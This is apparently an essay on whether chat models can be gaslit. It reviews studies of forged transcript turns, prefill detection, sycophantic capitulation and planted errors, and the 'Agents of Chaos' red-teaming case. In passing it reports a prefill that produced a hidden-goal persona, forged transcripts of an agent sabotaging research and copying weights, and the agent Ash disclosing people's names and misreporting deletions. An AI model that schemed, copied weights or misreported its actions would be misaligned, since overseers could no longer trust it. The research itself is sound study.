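Animals are a good test of whether a victim has to care about being believed. On Fricker's account of epistemic injustice, the primary harm affects a person's sense of herself as a knower, so it seems to require that she care whether others recognise her as one. In *Nonhuman Animals and Epistemic Injustice*, Lopez (2023) argues that animals can suffer epistemic injustice even if they don't care about such recognition.

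He does this by locating the harm in the loss of access to knowledge instead of in damage to the victim's self-image. Animals have an interest in knowing certain things, such as where to go in a drought, even if they can't ask. Many species learn these things from older members of the group, so people who remove those members deprive the rest of knowledge they need. Much of this knowledge is know-how. Lopez thinks this matters because people can treat someone's know-how unjustly without her noticing. For instance, colleagues might put a skilled worker's success down to luck without her ever finding out.

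Older female elephants remember how to survive droughts, and groups led by them are better at telling a male lion's roar from a female's, which matters because the two call for different defences. Groups that had lost older members to ivory poachers lost more calves in droughts and defended themselves less well. Bighorn sheep depend on experienced animals to know when and where to migrate. When people reintroduced the sheep to areas where they had died out, they didn't migrate at first, and later generations took decades to become good at it.

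Some of this applies to chat models. Lopez's argument requires only that animals act with goals, and he accepts a description of their beliefs as dispositions to behave in certain ways, which is little more than Chalmers requires for quasi-beliefs. A chat model also depends on knowledge stored outside itself. If it has no other access to the conversation, corrupting the transcript is a bit like removing the oldest elephant.

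The animals' interests don't carry over so easily to AI assistants. Lopez says that for animals the epistemic harm and the practical harm are inseparable, because a group that loses its knowledge may lose its calves. It isn't obvious that anything comparable happens to an assistant that is wrong about whether it picked 37 or 62. *A Posthumanist Social Epistemology* (2023) argues that leading accounts of epistemic injustice exclude nonhumans by making propositional language a condition of knowledge. Chat models are fluent in such language, but they have no clear stake in anything they say.

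Even if Lopez's argument applied fully to conversational AI, it would support a charge other than gaslighting. Poachers take knowledge away from the group without making any elephant doubt what she still knows. The nearest equivalent in a chat is a silent edit or the deletion of old turns, so the argument is more useful for claiming that these wrong a model in some other way.

### Network, conversation or character

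Anyone who thinks there is a victim has to say what it is. One candidate is the network that produces the text, which may also be answering thousands of other people whose transcripts nobody has edited. Chatting doesn't change the network's weights, so forty exchanges of forged mistakes don't affect its ability to multiply. If the network has any self-trust, only further training could reduce it, and training is more like Spear's mind-controlling drug than like persuasion.

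Chalmers prefers a second candidate, concluding that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. Congdon reports that Chalmers considers the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread across several machines, and a thread that links the processing in one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one click to the next although no single machine holds it.

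If the conversation's memory is part of what makes the interlocutor the same from one reply to the next, editing the transcript might give that interlocutor a false past, or it might end that interlocutor and start another whose past is fiction. On the second description, version A misleads nobody about a past they really had, because the interlocutor that said 408 no longer exists. A developer could even keep the original and edited transcripts and continue each, which Gregory couldn't do with Paula.

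Version C avoids the puzzle, since nobody edits anything. In every version, though, the self-trust at stake lasts only as long as the conversation, so the wrong seems small compared with Gregory's months of manipulation. But if the interlocutor exists only within the conversation, the damage could last for the rest of its existence.

The third candidate is the character, the assistant personality that a developer trains a network to produce. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the network to an author and the assistant to a character in its story. It suggests that attributing beliefs and goals to the network may be "fraught", but that it is sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with people in novels. On this view, the self-trust that gaslighting could damage is the assistant's confidence in its own abilities, which users see in every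 conversation.

A character in a story can have beliefs without there being anyone to wrong. Everyone agrees that Gregory gaslights Paula in *Gaslight*, but she is a character, and no real person suffered for it. The assistant differs from Paula in that a real user talks to it and it answers. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, thinks this kind of difference may matter. In Bowman and Fish's *Claude Finds God*, he suggests that a character may plausibly be an agent in some way if it is hard to dislodge and can be used to predict what the system does in many settings.

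A fabricated turn may also change which character the network produces. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its hidden reasoning for it, saying that it should not reveal its secret goal. The model's continuation gave the goal as "making paperclips" and included reasoning about how to hide it. They find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. They think the network produced a goal that suited an AI with a secret, drawing on familiar stories about AI takeover.

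One could say that the prefill convinced Claude it had a secret goal, or that it led the network to portray a different Claude. Similarly, the forty forged mistakes in Version D might persuade a competent assistant that it is incompetent, or they might lead the network to portray an incompetent assistant. Only persuading the assistant would be much like gaslighting. If the assistant still got new sums right but deferred to the user, that would favour the view that it had been persuaded. If its sums got worse, that would favour the view that the network was portraying an incompetent assistant. This evidence wouldn't be decisive, because people who lose confidence often get worse at things too.

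### Acting without knowing

The sceptic claims only that present models may lack experience, beliefs and interests. One reply is that if there is a real chance that a model can be wronged, mistreating it is a risk, even if it turns out that it couldn't be. Robert Long and nine other philosophers and researchers argued in 2024 that AI systems with interests of their own are a realistic prospect in the near future, and that companies should start preparing now.

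Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that there is someone to gaslight, and a researcher runs 1,000 conversations with forged mistakes and accusations. The expected number of wrongs is ten, although the actual number will probably be either zero or all 1,000. A small change, such as running fewer conversations, might avoid the risk. Sam Bowman of Anthropic says its staff increasingly try to engage with models in good faith and not hide things from them. But people could suffer if caution led safety researchers to stop testing models with fabricated turns.

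This reply supports taking care with models, but it doesn't show that the risk is one of gaslighting. A newborn baby has moral status but can't be gaslit, because she has no view of her own judgement to undermine. The risk of gaslighting a model is the chance that it can be wronged at all, multiplied by the chance that, if it can, this particular treatment is gaslighting. Research on consciousness may help estimate the first chance, but the second depends on questions about self-trust and testimony, and it varies from one edit to another. If chat models turned out to be conscious, silently changing 37 to 62 might be a more serious deception, but it still wouldn't give the assistant any reason to doubt itself.

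## Whether a model can tell that its past turns were altered

The argument from the missing record assumes that a chat model has nothing to check a false transcript against. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by inserting text into models' turns and asking the models whether they wrote it.

### What a model could check

An independent check is anything other than the transcript by which a model could test what the transcript says about its past. There are five obvious candidates:

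- The model can work the answer out again. This exposes a wrong product of 17 and 24, but it doesn't help with a promise or a name.
- It can consult a stable preference, such as one for indie games over blockbusters.
- It can look for its own style, including its usual length, punctuation and turns of phrase.
- It can estimate how likely it was to produce those words at that point in the conversation.
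- It can consult a record kept somewhere else, such as a log, a sent email or a copy that the user saved.

An outside record is the only direct evidence of what a model said earlier. With the other checks, the model has to infer what it said from what it would say. A chat model without tools can't reach an outside record, though an agent with tools sometimes can. If the transcript shows a coding agent deleting a file, for example, the agent can look for the file. But a developer who edits the transcript often controls the logs too. Anthropic's test for edited histories doesn't help Claude either, because it runs on Anthropic's servers and sends its error message to the developer.

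Even very unlikely words may be weak evidence of an edit. Suppose an assistant, when asked for a number between 1 and 100, would pick 62 only once in 1,000 tries, while an editor would pick any number with equal probability. A 62 in the transcript is then ten times more likely if someone edited that turn. But if people edit one such turn in 1,000, the chance that this one was edited is only about 1%. If they edit one in ten, the chance is about 53%. How much a model should doubt a surprising turn therefore depends on how common editing is, which the model usually has no way of knowing.

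### Why activations are not a second record

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The network's layers transform these numbers step by step, and each token's numbers depend on those of the tokens before it. The intermediate results are called activations. The model computes them from whatever text it receives, so they aren't a private memory of the conversation. If someone replaces 408 with 398, the next request produces activations for 398, and nothing is left over from 408. Companies often store activations temporarily to save computing time, but they can reuse them only for text that hasn't changed.

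Editing a model's answer doesn't change the activations for the question before it, because each token draws only on earlier ones. Those activations are in effect the same as when the model was about to reply, unless someone has since removed hidden reasoning between the question and the answer, and they already make some replies more likely than others. From a later turn, a model could therefore compare what it was inclined to say with what the transcript shows.

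For 17 × 24, the inclination would be to answer 408. In the number game, it would be a spread of probabilities over many numbers, from which the program drew 37 at random. Only the text records the result of that draw, so once someone has changed the text, the activations can't show that the number was 37.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models use this kind of trace. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and supplied a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that they hadn't meant it.

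A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out from scratch that "bread" was an unlikely reply. Or it could check its activations from before the reply, which already contained a prediction of what it would say. To find out which, Lindsey changed the activations but not the text. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a pattern that roughly represents the idea of bread. He then added this pattern to the activations for the original sentence, before the planted word.

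With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up explanations for why the word had come to mind. In one example it found its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To check that the effect didn't come from just any interference, he also ran trials in which he added nothing or added the pattern for some other word. Adding the right pattern after the planted word, on the line that asked about it, did not have a similar effect. The timing suggests that Opus 4.1 was using something from before its supposed reply. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect among the Claude models he tested, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

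In the film *Gaslight*, Gregory can plant a watch in Paula's handbag, but he can't make her remember taking it. Lindsey planted something close to an intention to give the forged reply. Someone who can only edit a transcript can't do this directly, so the model's earlier inclination may survive as evidence against the forgery. But an editor could presumably change that inclination too, by rewriting the text before the reply. For example, "bread" would be a natural reply after an invented chat about baking.

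The study shows that models can make this kind of check, but not that they do so reliably. Lindsey stresses that models' introspective abilities are highly unreliable and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. He used only one or a few wordings for each experiment, and models never encounter altered activations in ordinary use. A random word is also easier to spot than most edits, which replace one sensible answer with another.

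### A test with trivial preferences

Wang and colleagues used more plausible forgeries in their test with indie games and blockbusters. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 questions about everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and cut these to 1,527, mainly by removing duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They kept the choices trivial because a model that rejects a forged plan to take over the world may only be refusing to do something bad, without noticing that it didn't write the plan.

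Eight models had enough stable preferences to test: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. Opus 4.5 had 652 usable questions.

The researchers inserted text as one of the model's past turns, as the start of its reply, or as its reasoning. In the main test, the same model had written this text in a separate request, with instructions to favour a given option. The inserted words therefore probably resembled the model's own, although it hadn't produced them in this conversation. After the model replied, the researchers told it that some of its earlier content might have been inserted, and asked it to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning.

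Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of insertions that opposed its preferences and never flagged a genuine text. Wang and colleagues summarise such results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of forgeries the model flags and the share of genuine texts it accepts.

| Inserted text | Forgeries flagged | Genuine texts accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past turn | 9% | 100% | (9 + 100) ÷ 2 = 54.5% |
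| Start of the reply | 35% | 100% | (35 + 100) ÷ 2 = 67.5% |
| Reasoning | 34% | 100% | (34 + 100) ÷ 2 = 67% |

This explains the paper's range of 55–68%. A model that always answered "me" would score 50%, so the result for past turns is barely better than never suspecting an edit. The average also hides how uneven the performance is. If Opus 4.5 read 200 past turns, half of them forged, it would flag nine, all correctly, and claim the other 191 as its own, although 91 of those (48%) would be forgeries. In this case, an answer of "me" is almost no evidence that a turn is unaltered, although "not me" is strong evidence of an edit.

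Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.5 in the study, flagging 89% of the forged reasoning and 66% of the forged openings. It also wrongly flagged up to 4% of genuine texts. But the two models answered different sets of questions, so Wang and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged almost nothing.

How the researchers asked also made a large difference. When they let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing insertions reached 96% for forged reasoning. For past turns, it rose from near chance to about 70%, either when the model reasoned first or when the prompt explained in detail how insertions work and what signs to look for. When they asked only whether it had written every word of its previous turns, accuracy fell below the original level. The 9–35% figures therefore underestimate what Opus 4.5 can do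 when someone asks the right question, but they may overestimate what it does in an ordinary conversation, where nobody mentions tampering.

### What gives a forgery away

Wang and colleagues collected 2,322 of Opus 4.5's explanations for answering "not me" and had another Claude model sort them. When the reasoning was forged, Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mostly the visible marker that opens a reasoning passage, which it rarely writes when answering casual questions. The marker appeared because of how the researchers inserted the text, so the high scores for reasoning are weak evidence that a model can recognize its own reasoning.

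The explanations for past turns are more informative. In about 69% of them, the model mentioned a voice that didn't sound right, and in 50% it mentioned a contradiction between the old answer and the one it had just given. In others, it pointed out that the text described experiences it doesn't have. For example, Opus 4.5 disowned a stated preference for chewy gummies, saying it can't taste anything. The reasons the model gave may not be what led it to its answer, though.

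Experiments with style support the explanations. When the researchers had each model imitate samples of its own ordinary answers before writing the forgeries, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for both openings and past turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. When the researchers instead rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them, but DeepSeek V3 claimed all 2,076 of its pirate insertions as its own. Some models may have been playing along with the absurd style, but DeepSeek probably has little ability to recognize what it would normally say.

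Forgeries are much harder for models to spot when they imitate the model's own style, which suggests that models don't remember their earlier replies. A person who remembers what she said can recognize a false quote even if it sounds like her.

### Resisting without noticing

A model can decline to follow a fabricated turn without detecting the fabrication, so Wang and colleagues measured resistance separately from detection. They counted a model as resisting if its final answer differed from the option that the inserted text favoured.

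In Opus 4.5, one happened without the other in 32–40% of trials:

| Inserted text | Flags it but goes along | Resists but doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Past turn | 4% | 28% |
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. Opus 4.5 had nearly five times higher odds of flagging an insertion when another model had rephrased it in its own style, but the rephrasing had no clear effect on resistance. When an insertion argued against Opus 4.5's preference, the odds of resistance were about 32 times higher, while the odds of flagging were less than twice as high. Some of that contrast comes from the definition of resistance, since the only way a model can resist text it agrees with is to abandon its own preference. But resistance also rose with how consistently Opus 4.5 had chosen the same option, while detection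 stayed about the same.

Models that resisted a forged past turn most often gave their preferred answer without mentioning the earlier one. In other cases they explained the change, and the explanations show how they interpreted the past turn. After a forged answer in favour of open-plan offices, Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and added, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." It kept its preference but accepted the forged answer as its own and invented a motive for it.

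The same thing happened with weightier questions. The researchers assembled 331 items on ethics and on whether a model would endorse statements about, for example, seeking power. Opus 4.5's resistance to forged reasoning rose from about 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy in detecting the forgery fell to 53%. One forged turn claimed that it was morally wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed this position and wrote, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree." In essentially none of the 493 continuations in which Opus 4.5 resisted did it say that the inserted text wasn't its own. When it objected explicitly, it attributed the problem to a loaded question or its own mistake.

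Resistance by itself therefore doesn't protect a model from a false view of its past. A person who talked like this would judge well about nieces but wrongly believe that she had recently said something ridiculous. Enough of these beliefs could give her reason to trust her judgement less, even though she had judged correctly each time.

In some trials, Opus 4.5 went along with a forged opening and argued for the option that the opening favoured, but answered "not me" when asked whether it had written that part. Its final answer alone would have suggested that the forgery had persuaded it. But the researchers asked about authorship only afterwards, so it may not have noticed the forgery while it was writing.

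### Longer transcripts and borrowed work

Agents that write software or manage email produce much longer transcripts, which offer more clues but also more ways to be wrong. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 invented transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of them. But the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly for comparison, so a model that simply denied all wrongdoing would have scored just as well.

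The researchers did have such a comparison for harmless work. Six models produced transcripts of ordinary chats, office tasks and software repairs, and each model was then asked which transcripts were its own. On the repairs, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80% with one wording of the question, but this fell to 52% when it was invited to reason first. On the chats, it was near chance. GPT-5.2 reached 74% on the chats but did worse than chance on the repairs.

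Some of these successes didn't depend on recognising an author. The researchers' software had added a hidden string of characters to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the string as evidence that it hadn't written them. Some models also tended to claim work that had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, and claimed the work as its own. "I remember the whole thinking process," it wrote, and then described the repair, which it had just read about in the transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and disowned nearly all the software repairs it saw, including most of its own successful ones.

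In another experiment, 14 models read the same 198 conversations, some with one assistant turn replaced, and rated how suspicious a given turn was. Opus 4.6 did best. It would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models rated the original turns as more suspicious on average.

The models seldom used this ability unless someone asked. When the researchers only told them to continue, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of its replies. In one conversation, a user was upset about a Holocaust denier, and the researchers replaced an assistant turn with a passage about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked about that turn, but when asked to continue, it consoled the user and ignored the passage.

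Four of the same researchers had reached a similar view in *Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, which described the ability as shallow, inconsistent across models and datasets, and rarely spontaneous. The June paper calls it "substantial" in frontier models, but its evidence about style, formatting and success explains why the earlier post called it shallow. None of the ten openly published models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reliably recognised answers that someone else had begun for them, according to PulseAugur's *LLMs fail to reliably self-report adversarial prefill attacks, study finds*.

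Wang and colleagues want developers to measure this ability before releasing a model. Outsiders can repeat only part of their work on Anthropic's newer models, which reject prefills but still accept invented past turns. Opus 4.5's lowest score was also on past turns, so that score may be the most useful one to update.

### Recognition and memory

The experiments suggest that some models can recognise what they would say, at least when prompted. They don't show that any model remembers what it said. Lindsey's trace comes closest to a memory because it dates from before the reply, but it records what the model was inclined to say, not that the model said it.

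People sometimes have to rely on recognition too. Suppose a retired teacher is shown a school report from thirty years ago with her name at the bottom. She doesn't remember writing it, but it calls a child "lazy", a word she always refused to use about pupils. That gives her a good reason to doubt the report, and someone who wanted to shake her confidence could try to argue her out of that doubt. So recognition alone can conflict with the record, and the argument from the missing record fails when a model can recognize whether a turn is its own.

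If someone alters a word in a teacher's old report to make it harsher, she can detect the change only by thinking that the word isn't hers. If she thinks only that the report was unfair, she will conclude that she used to be harsher than she realised. Most of Opus 4.5's resistance to forged past turns was like this. It disagreed with what a turn said but didn't dispute having written it, and it took the disagreement as evidence that it had made a mistake.

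What prompts the doubt also matters. In version B of the arithmetic example, the user says, "You said 398", which assumes the transcript is accurate and questions the assistant's competence. Wang and colleagues' models did worst when the question didn't raise the possibility of insertion, and this accusation makes that possibility even less obvious. A capable model might therefore have grounds for doubting the transcript and never use them. Whether unused grounds amount to a conflict depends partly on how gaslighting is defined. Spear's gaslighter tries to win a disagreement that the victim is aware of, and an assistant that would answer "not me" if asked, but isn't asked, isn't aware of any disagreement.

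A real memory wouldn't guarantee a conflict either. Many people in the brand experiment accepted the doctored photographs although they had chosen different brands. But they could have remembered their choices, whereas an assistant whose 37 has been changed to 62 has no way to recognise or recall the original number. The argument from the missing record holds for that edit unless someone kept a copy elsewhere.

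## Whether a model's trust in its own judgement can be worn down

An assistant that mistakes a forged 398 for its own answer may still trust its arithmetic as much as before. It is more likely to lose that trust in version B, where the user tells it that it keeps getting sums wrong, or in version D, where its history contains a long run of planted mistakes. Researchers have tried both treatments on models, but usually separately.

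It is easy to read too much into the results, because at least three things can happen to an assistant whose user insists that 17 × 24 isn't 408:

- It gives up the claim. It agrees that the answer is 398, then handles the next question as it normally would.
- It loses confidence in general. It becomes hesitant or unreliable about things nobody has challenged, such as which of two sentences is grammatical.
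- It starts deferring to the challenger. It accepts what this user tells it about other subjects too, even when it could have worked out the truth for itself.

Giving up a claim is poor evidence of lost self-trust, because people also concede points when they hear a good argument, want to end a quarrel, or think the other person is better at maths. A general loss of confidence is much closer to what Gregory wants. Lasting deference resembles it too, since a gaslighter wants his word to replace his victim's judgement. But an employee can agree with everything his boss says while privately thinking she is wrong, so deference is better evidence of lost self-trust when confidence has fallen as well.

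### Contradicting a right answer

Machine-learning researchers use the term "gaslighting negation" for a test in which a model answers a question correctly, the user says the answer is wrong, and the researchers count how often the model changes it. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that interpret video, the user challenges the answer by posing as an expert or supervisor, flatly asserting something false, or expressing frustration and disappointment.

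Models do badly on these tests. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both reason before they answer, answered questions about images, including mathematical problems and charts. o4-mini's average accuracy across three sets of questions fell from 73.2% to 47.6% after the user denied its answers, a net loss of about a third of its right answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 35.4 percentage points on the mathematical set.

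The size of the drop varies a lot between models. In *Don't Deceive Me* (2025), LLaVA-v1.5, a small open model, fell from 63% to 43%, while InternVL2 fell only from 77% to 71%. The researchers traced the effect mostly to the models' attention to text, and shifting attention away from it recovered between 0.4 and 2.5 points. These cases look like Kirk-Giannini's yellow vase, in which someone denies what the target can plainly see. But a model could fail the test because it gives too much weight to words over pictures, without forming any view of how reliable its own vision is.

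Models abandon correct answers more often in longer arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models in three-turn arguments that used seven persuasive techniques. GPT-4o did best on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, but it kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases. The first turn had the largest effect. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist persuasion better.

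Some studies also measured confidence, which gets closer to self-doubt. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models' confidence dropped steeply before they abandoned an answer in the first two turns. Their confidence held up for longer in answers that lasted until the third or fourth turn, and the researchers thought this suggested gradual erosion. Contrary to the usual pattern, Qwen 2.5-7B started out less confident in the answers it never gave up than in those it did.

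A case study in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) describes a model whose confidence grew while it kept its answer and fell sharply once it switched to a wrong one. This pattern resembles a person agreeing without being convinced. But different measures of confidence can give conflicting results. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which the probability a model gave to the words of its answer rose when it switched to a wrong one. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence of doubt. These scores also measure confidence only in the disputed answer, and a person can become unsure when the French Revolution began without losing faith in her memory.

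### When the model can see its first answer

Psychologists can't easily find out what a person would think if she had forgotten an answer she just gave, because she usually remembers it. With a chat model, researchers can remove the answer from the transcript. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to study how models change their minds.

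Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it gave to each. Then they asked again, adding made-up advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. In half the trials Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence when the advice was blank, although it had received no new information.

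Gemma gave an answer extra weight only when the answer was presented as its own. When the researchers said that the first answer came from a different model, Gemma changed it about as often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This is something like self-trust, and a forger could exploit it by writing under the assistant's name.

The researchers did try one forgery, on a task so easy that Gemma could see the mistake. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the forged answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its genuine answers. The experiment doesn't show how often Gemma would abandon a forged answer to a question it found hard.

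Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. Suppose it is 80% sure of option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence in b should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, Gemma's confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch to answer a. Supporting advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to whoever is advising them.

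This is a real bias towards criticism. But each question was separate from the others, so the experiment can't show whether a model that has lost an argument about one city becomes less sure about the next.

### Planting errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, came closer to version D. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

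They scored each turn separately, so that an old mistake didn't automatically cause a new one. If the forged history gave the running total as 50 instead of 60, and the next word was worth 7, 57 counted as correct.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate after a correct history, so the length of the conversation did little to reduce their accuracy, but planted errors lowered it too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

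The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. With their thinking mode switched on, they stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to work step by step didn't help, and asking them to check their answers helped only partly. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had taught the thinking models to aim for success at the task instead of continuing the text. They also noticed that the models' reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. The models therefore seem to have stayed accurate without considering the evidence against themselves, rather than by considering and rejecting it.

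Nobody in this experiment told the models that they were bad at arithmetic, and the researchers measured only accuracy on the same task. Imitation explains the results at least as well as self-doubt does. A person who had lost faith in their arithmetic would probably slow down, recheck their work or ask for help. The models that ran without thinking enabled were told to answer directly, so they had little chance to do any of these.

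*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes something similar without planted errors. Nine models acted as a controller for 36 turns, seeing either their own earlier replies or what the real controller had said. Under the most detailed prompt, models that saw their own replies got worse within ten turns and never recovered. One answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a handoff that it managed correctly once the researchers restored the true history. Under less detailed prompts, it made no difference which history the models saw. After seeing the real controller volunteer wind and altimeter readings, models also volunteered readings but invented the numbers, which can be explained by copying but not by a loss of confidence.

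Sinha's result and the negation tests also suggest different causes. Reasoning protected Qwen3 from a bad history, but it didn't protect o4-mini from a user who told it that it was wrong. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. Still, if both treatments worked by undermining self-trust, one would expect reasoning to help against both or neither.

The label on an error affects whether a model rejects it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the same words, labelled as a user message, a tool output or a stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the false step when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when it also appeared as a memory. Rejections rose significantly under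 at least one of the three labels in ten of the twelve combinations of model and subject. Each combination was tested on only 30 problems, and part of the effect came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, whatever the label.

Chen and colleagues found that models often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the false step, so they may not have believed it. Failing to mention an error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model trusts itself too much to notice it.

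### After the pressure stops

If a model had lost its self-trust, the effect should outlast the argument that caused it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven small and medium-sized open models and 500 questions from each of two collections. A user repeatedly pushed one wrong answer, for instance that toads and frogs are different species, and then withdrew it or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman then compared the probability the model gave to the wrong answer after this exchange with the probability it gave when nobody had argued with it.

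Much of the damage remained after an instruction to ignore the earlier pressure. On the harder collection, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong answer 66 percentage points more probability than in a fresh conversation. Two larger Qwen models had almost recovered on the easier collection but not on the harder one. When the user said, "I was wrong earlier", or the system issued a stronger instruction, models returned fully to normal in only two or three of the fourteen combinations of model and collection. Deleting the argument from the transcript returned all fourteen to normal.

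The retractions seem to have failed because the old argument was still in the transcript and still affected what the model wrote next. Deference to the user is a weaker explanation, since a deferential model should have dropped the wrong answer as soon as the user did. Simple repetition doesn't explain the failures, because mentioning the wrong answer didn't have the same effect as arguing for it.

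Trusted evidence worked much better than an apology. When Shnaidman left the argument in place but added evidence taken from the test itself, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. In *Not One Belief*, however, evidence corrected a persistent error only when it contained the words of the right answer, so a model that recovers this way may be copying the answer rather than regaining its judgement.

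Shnaidman asked the same question again at the end, so the experiment measures how long a model gives up one claim. Tests that move on to an unrelated subject are hard to find. The nearest hint is in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which reports that a long conversation about chakras shifted certain patterns inside a model. The shift partly reversed when the researchers added an exchange in which the model was told it was under evaluation and criticised its earlier replies. They suggest that criticising one aspect of its behaviour might have made the model less confident in later answers, and leave this for future work. The model may also just have taken on the role of a critic.

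### An agent that kept making concessions

*Agents of Chaos* describes a messier case, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break AI agents. One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5 and had email, a chat server and files that stored its memories. It had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent.

One of them, Alex, confronted it in a public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. Alex dismissed this and demanded more, telling Ash it would keep violating people's privacy unless it deleted everything. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files and showed Alex a record of the changes. It offered to delete its whole memory file, then called that demand disproportionate and backed out. "So you lied to me, again??" Alex wrote. He finally told Ash to leave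 the server. Ash agreed and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept replying whenever someone new addressed it.

Ash's own statements made things worse. It had said the record was gone, but the names were still in the current conversation, so it could discuss Alex with a second researcher. Its explanation of the difference between the record and the conversation was accurate but sounded like an excuse.

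The researchers see "clear signs of gaslighting" in how people treated Ash, but write more cautiously that the exchange "may be understood as an abusive dynamic that imitates structured human patterns of gaslighting", and call it simulated. They explain elsewhere that words such as "believed" refer only to what agents did and reported, and that they make no claims about inner experience. Their remark that gaslighting can be expected to put models into an artificial "depression" is more speculative, and Ash's case does not test it.

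Ash gave way on much more than the original complaint, which makes this the best example so far of deference spreading. But it isn't clear that Ash doubted its judgement. Alex mainly attacked its honesty and its treatment of other people, and the privacy violation was real. The researchers think Ash confused making amends with obeying, because its training made it responsive to people in distress. Ash also refused to erase its memory, even when Alex offered forgiveness in return. When its owner said that the server was Ash's and that Ash could kick people out, it immediately agreed to stay. After an hour of concessions, Ash was apparently as ready to obey its owner as before, which suggests that it deferred to whoever seemed to have a claim on it at the time.

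### A model that called the truth a trick

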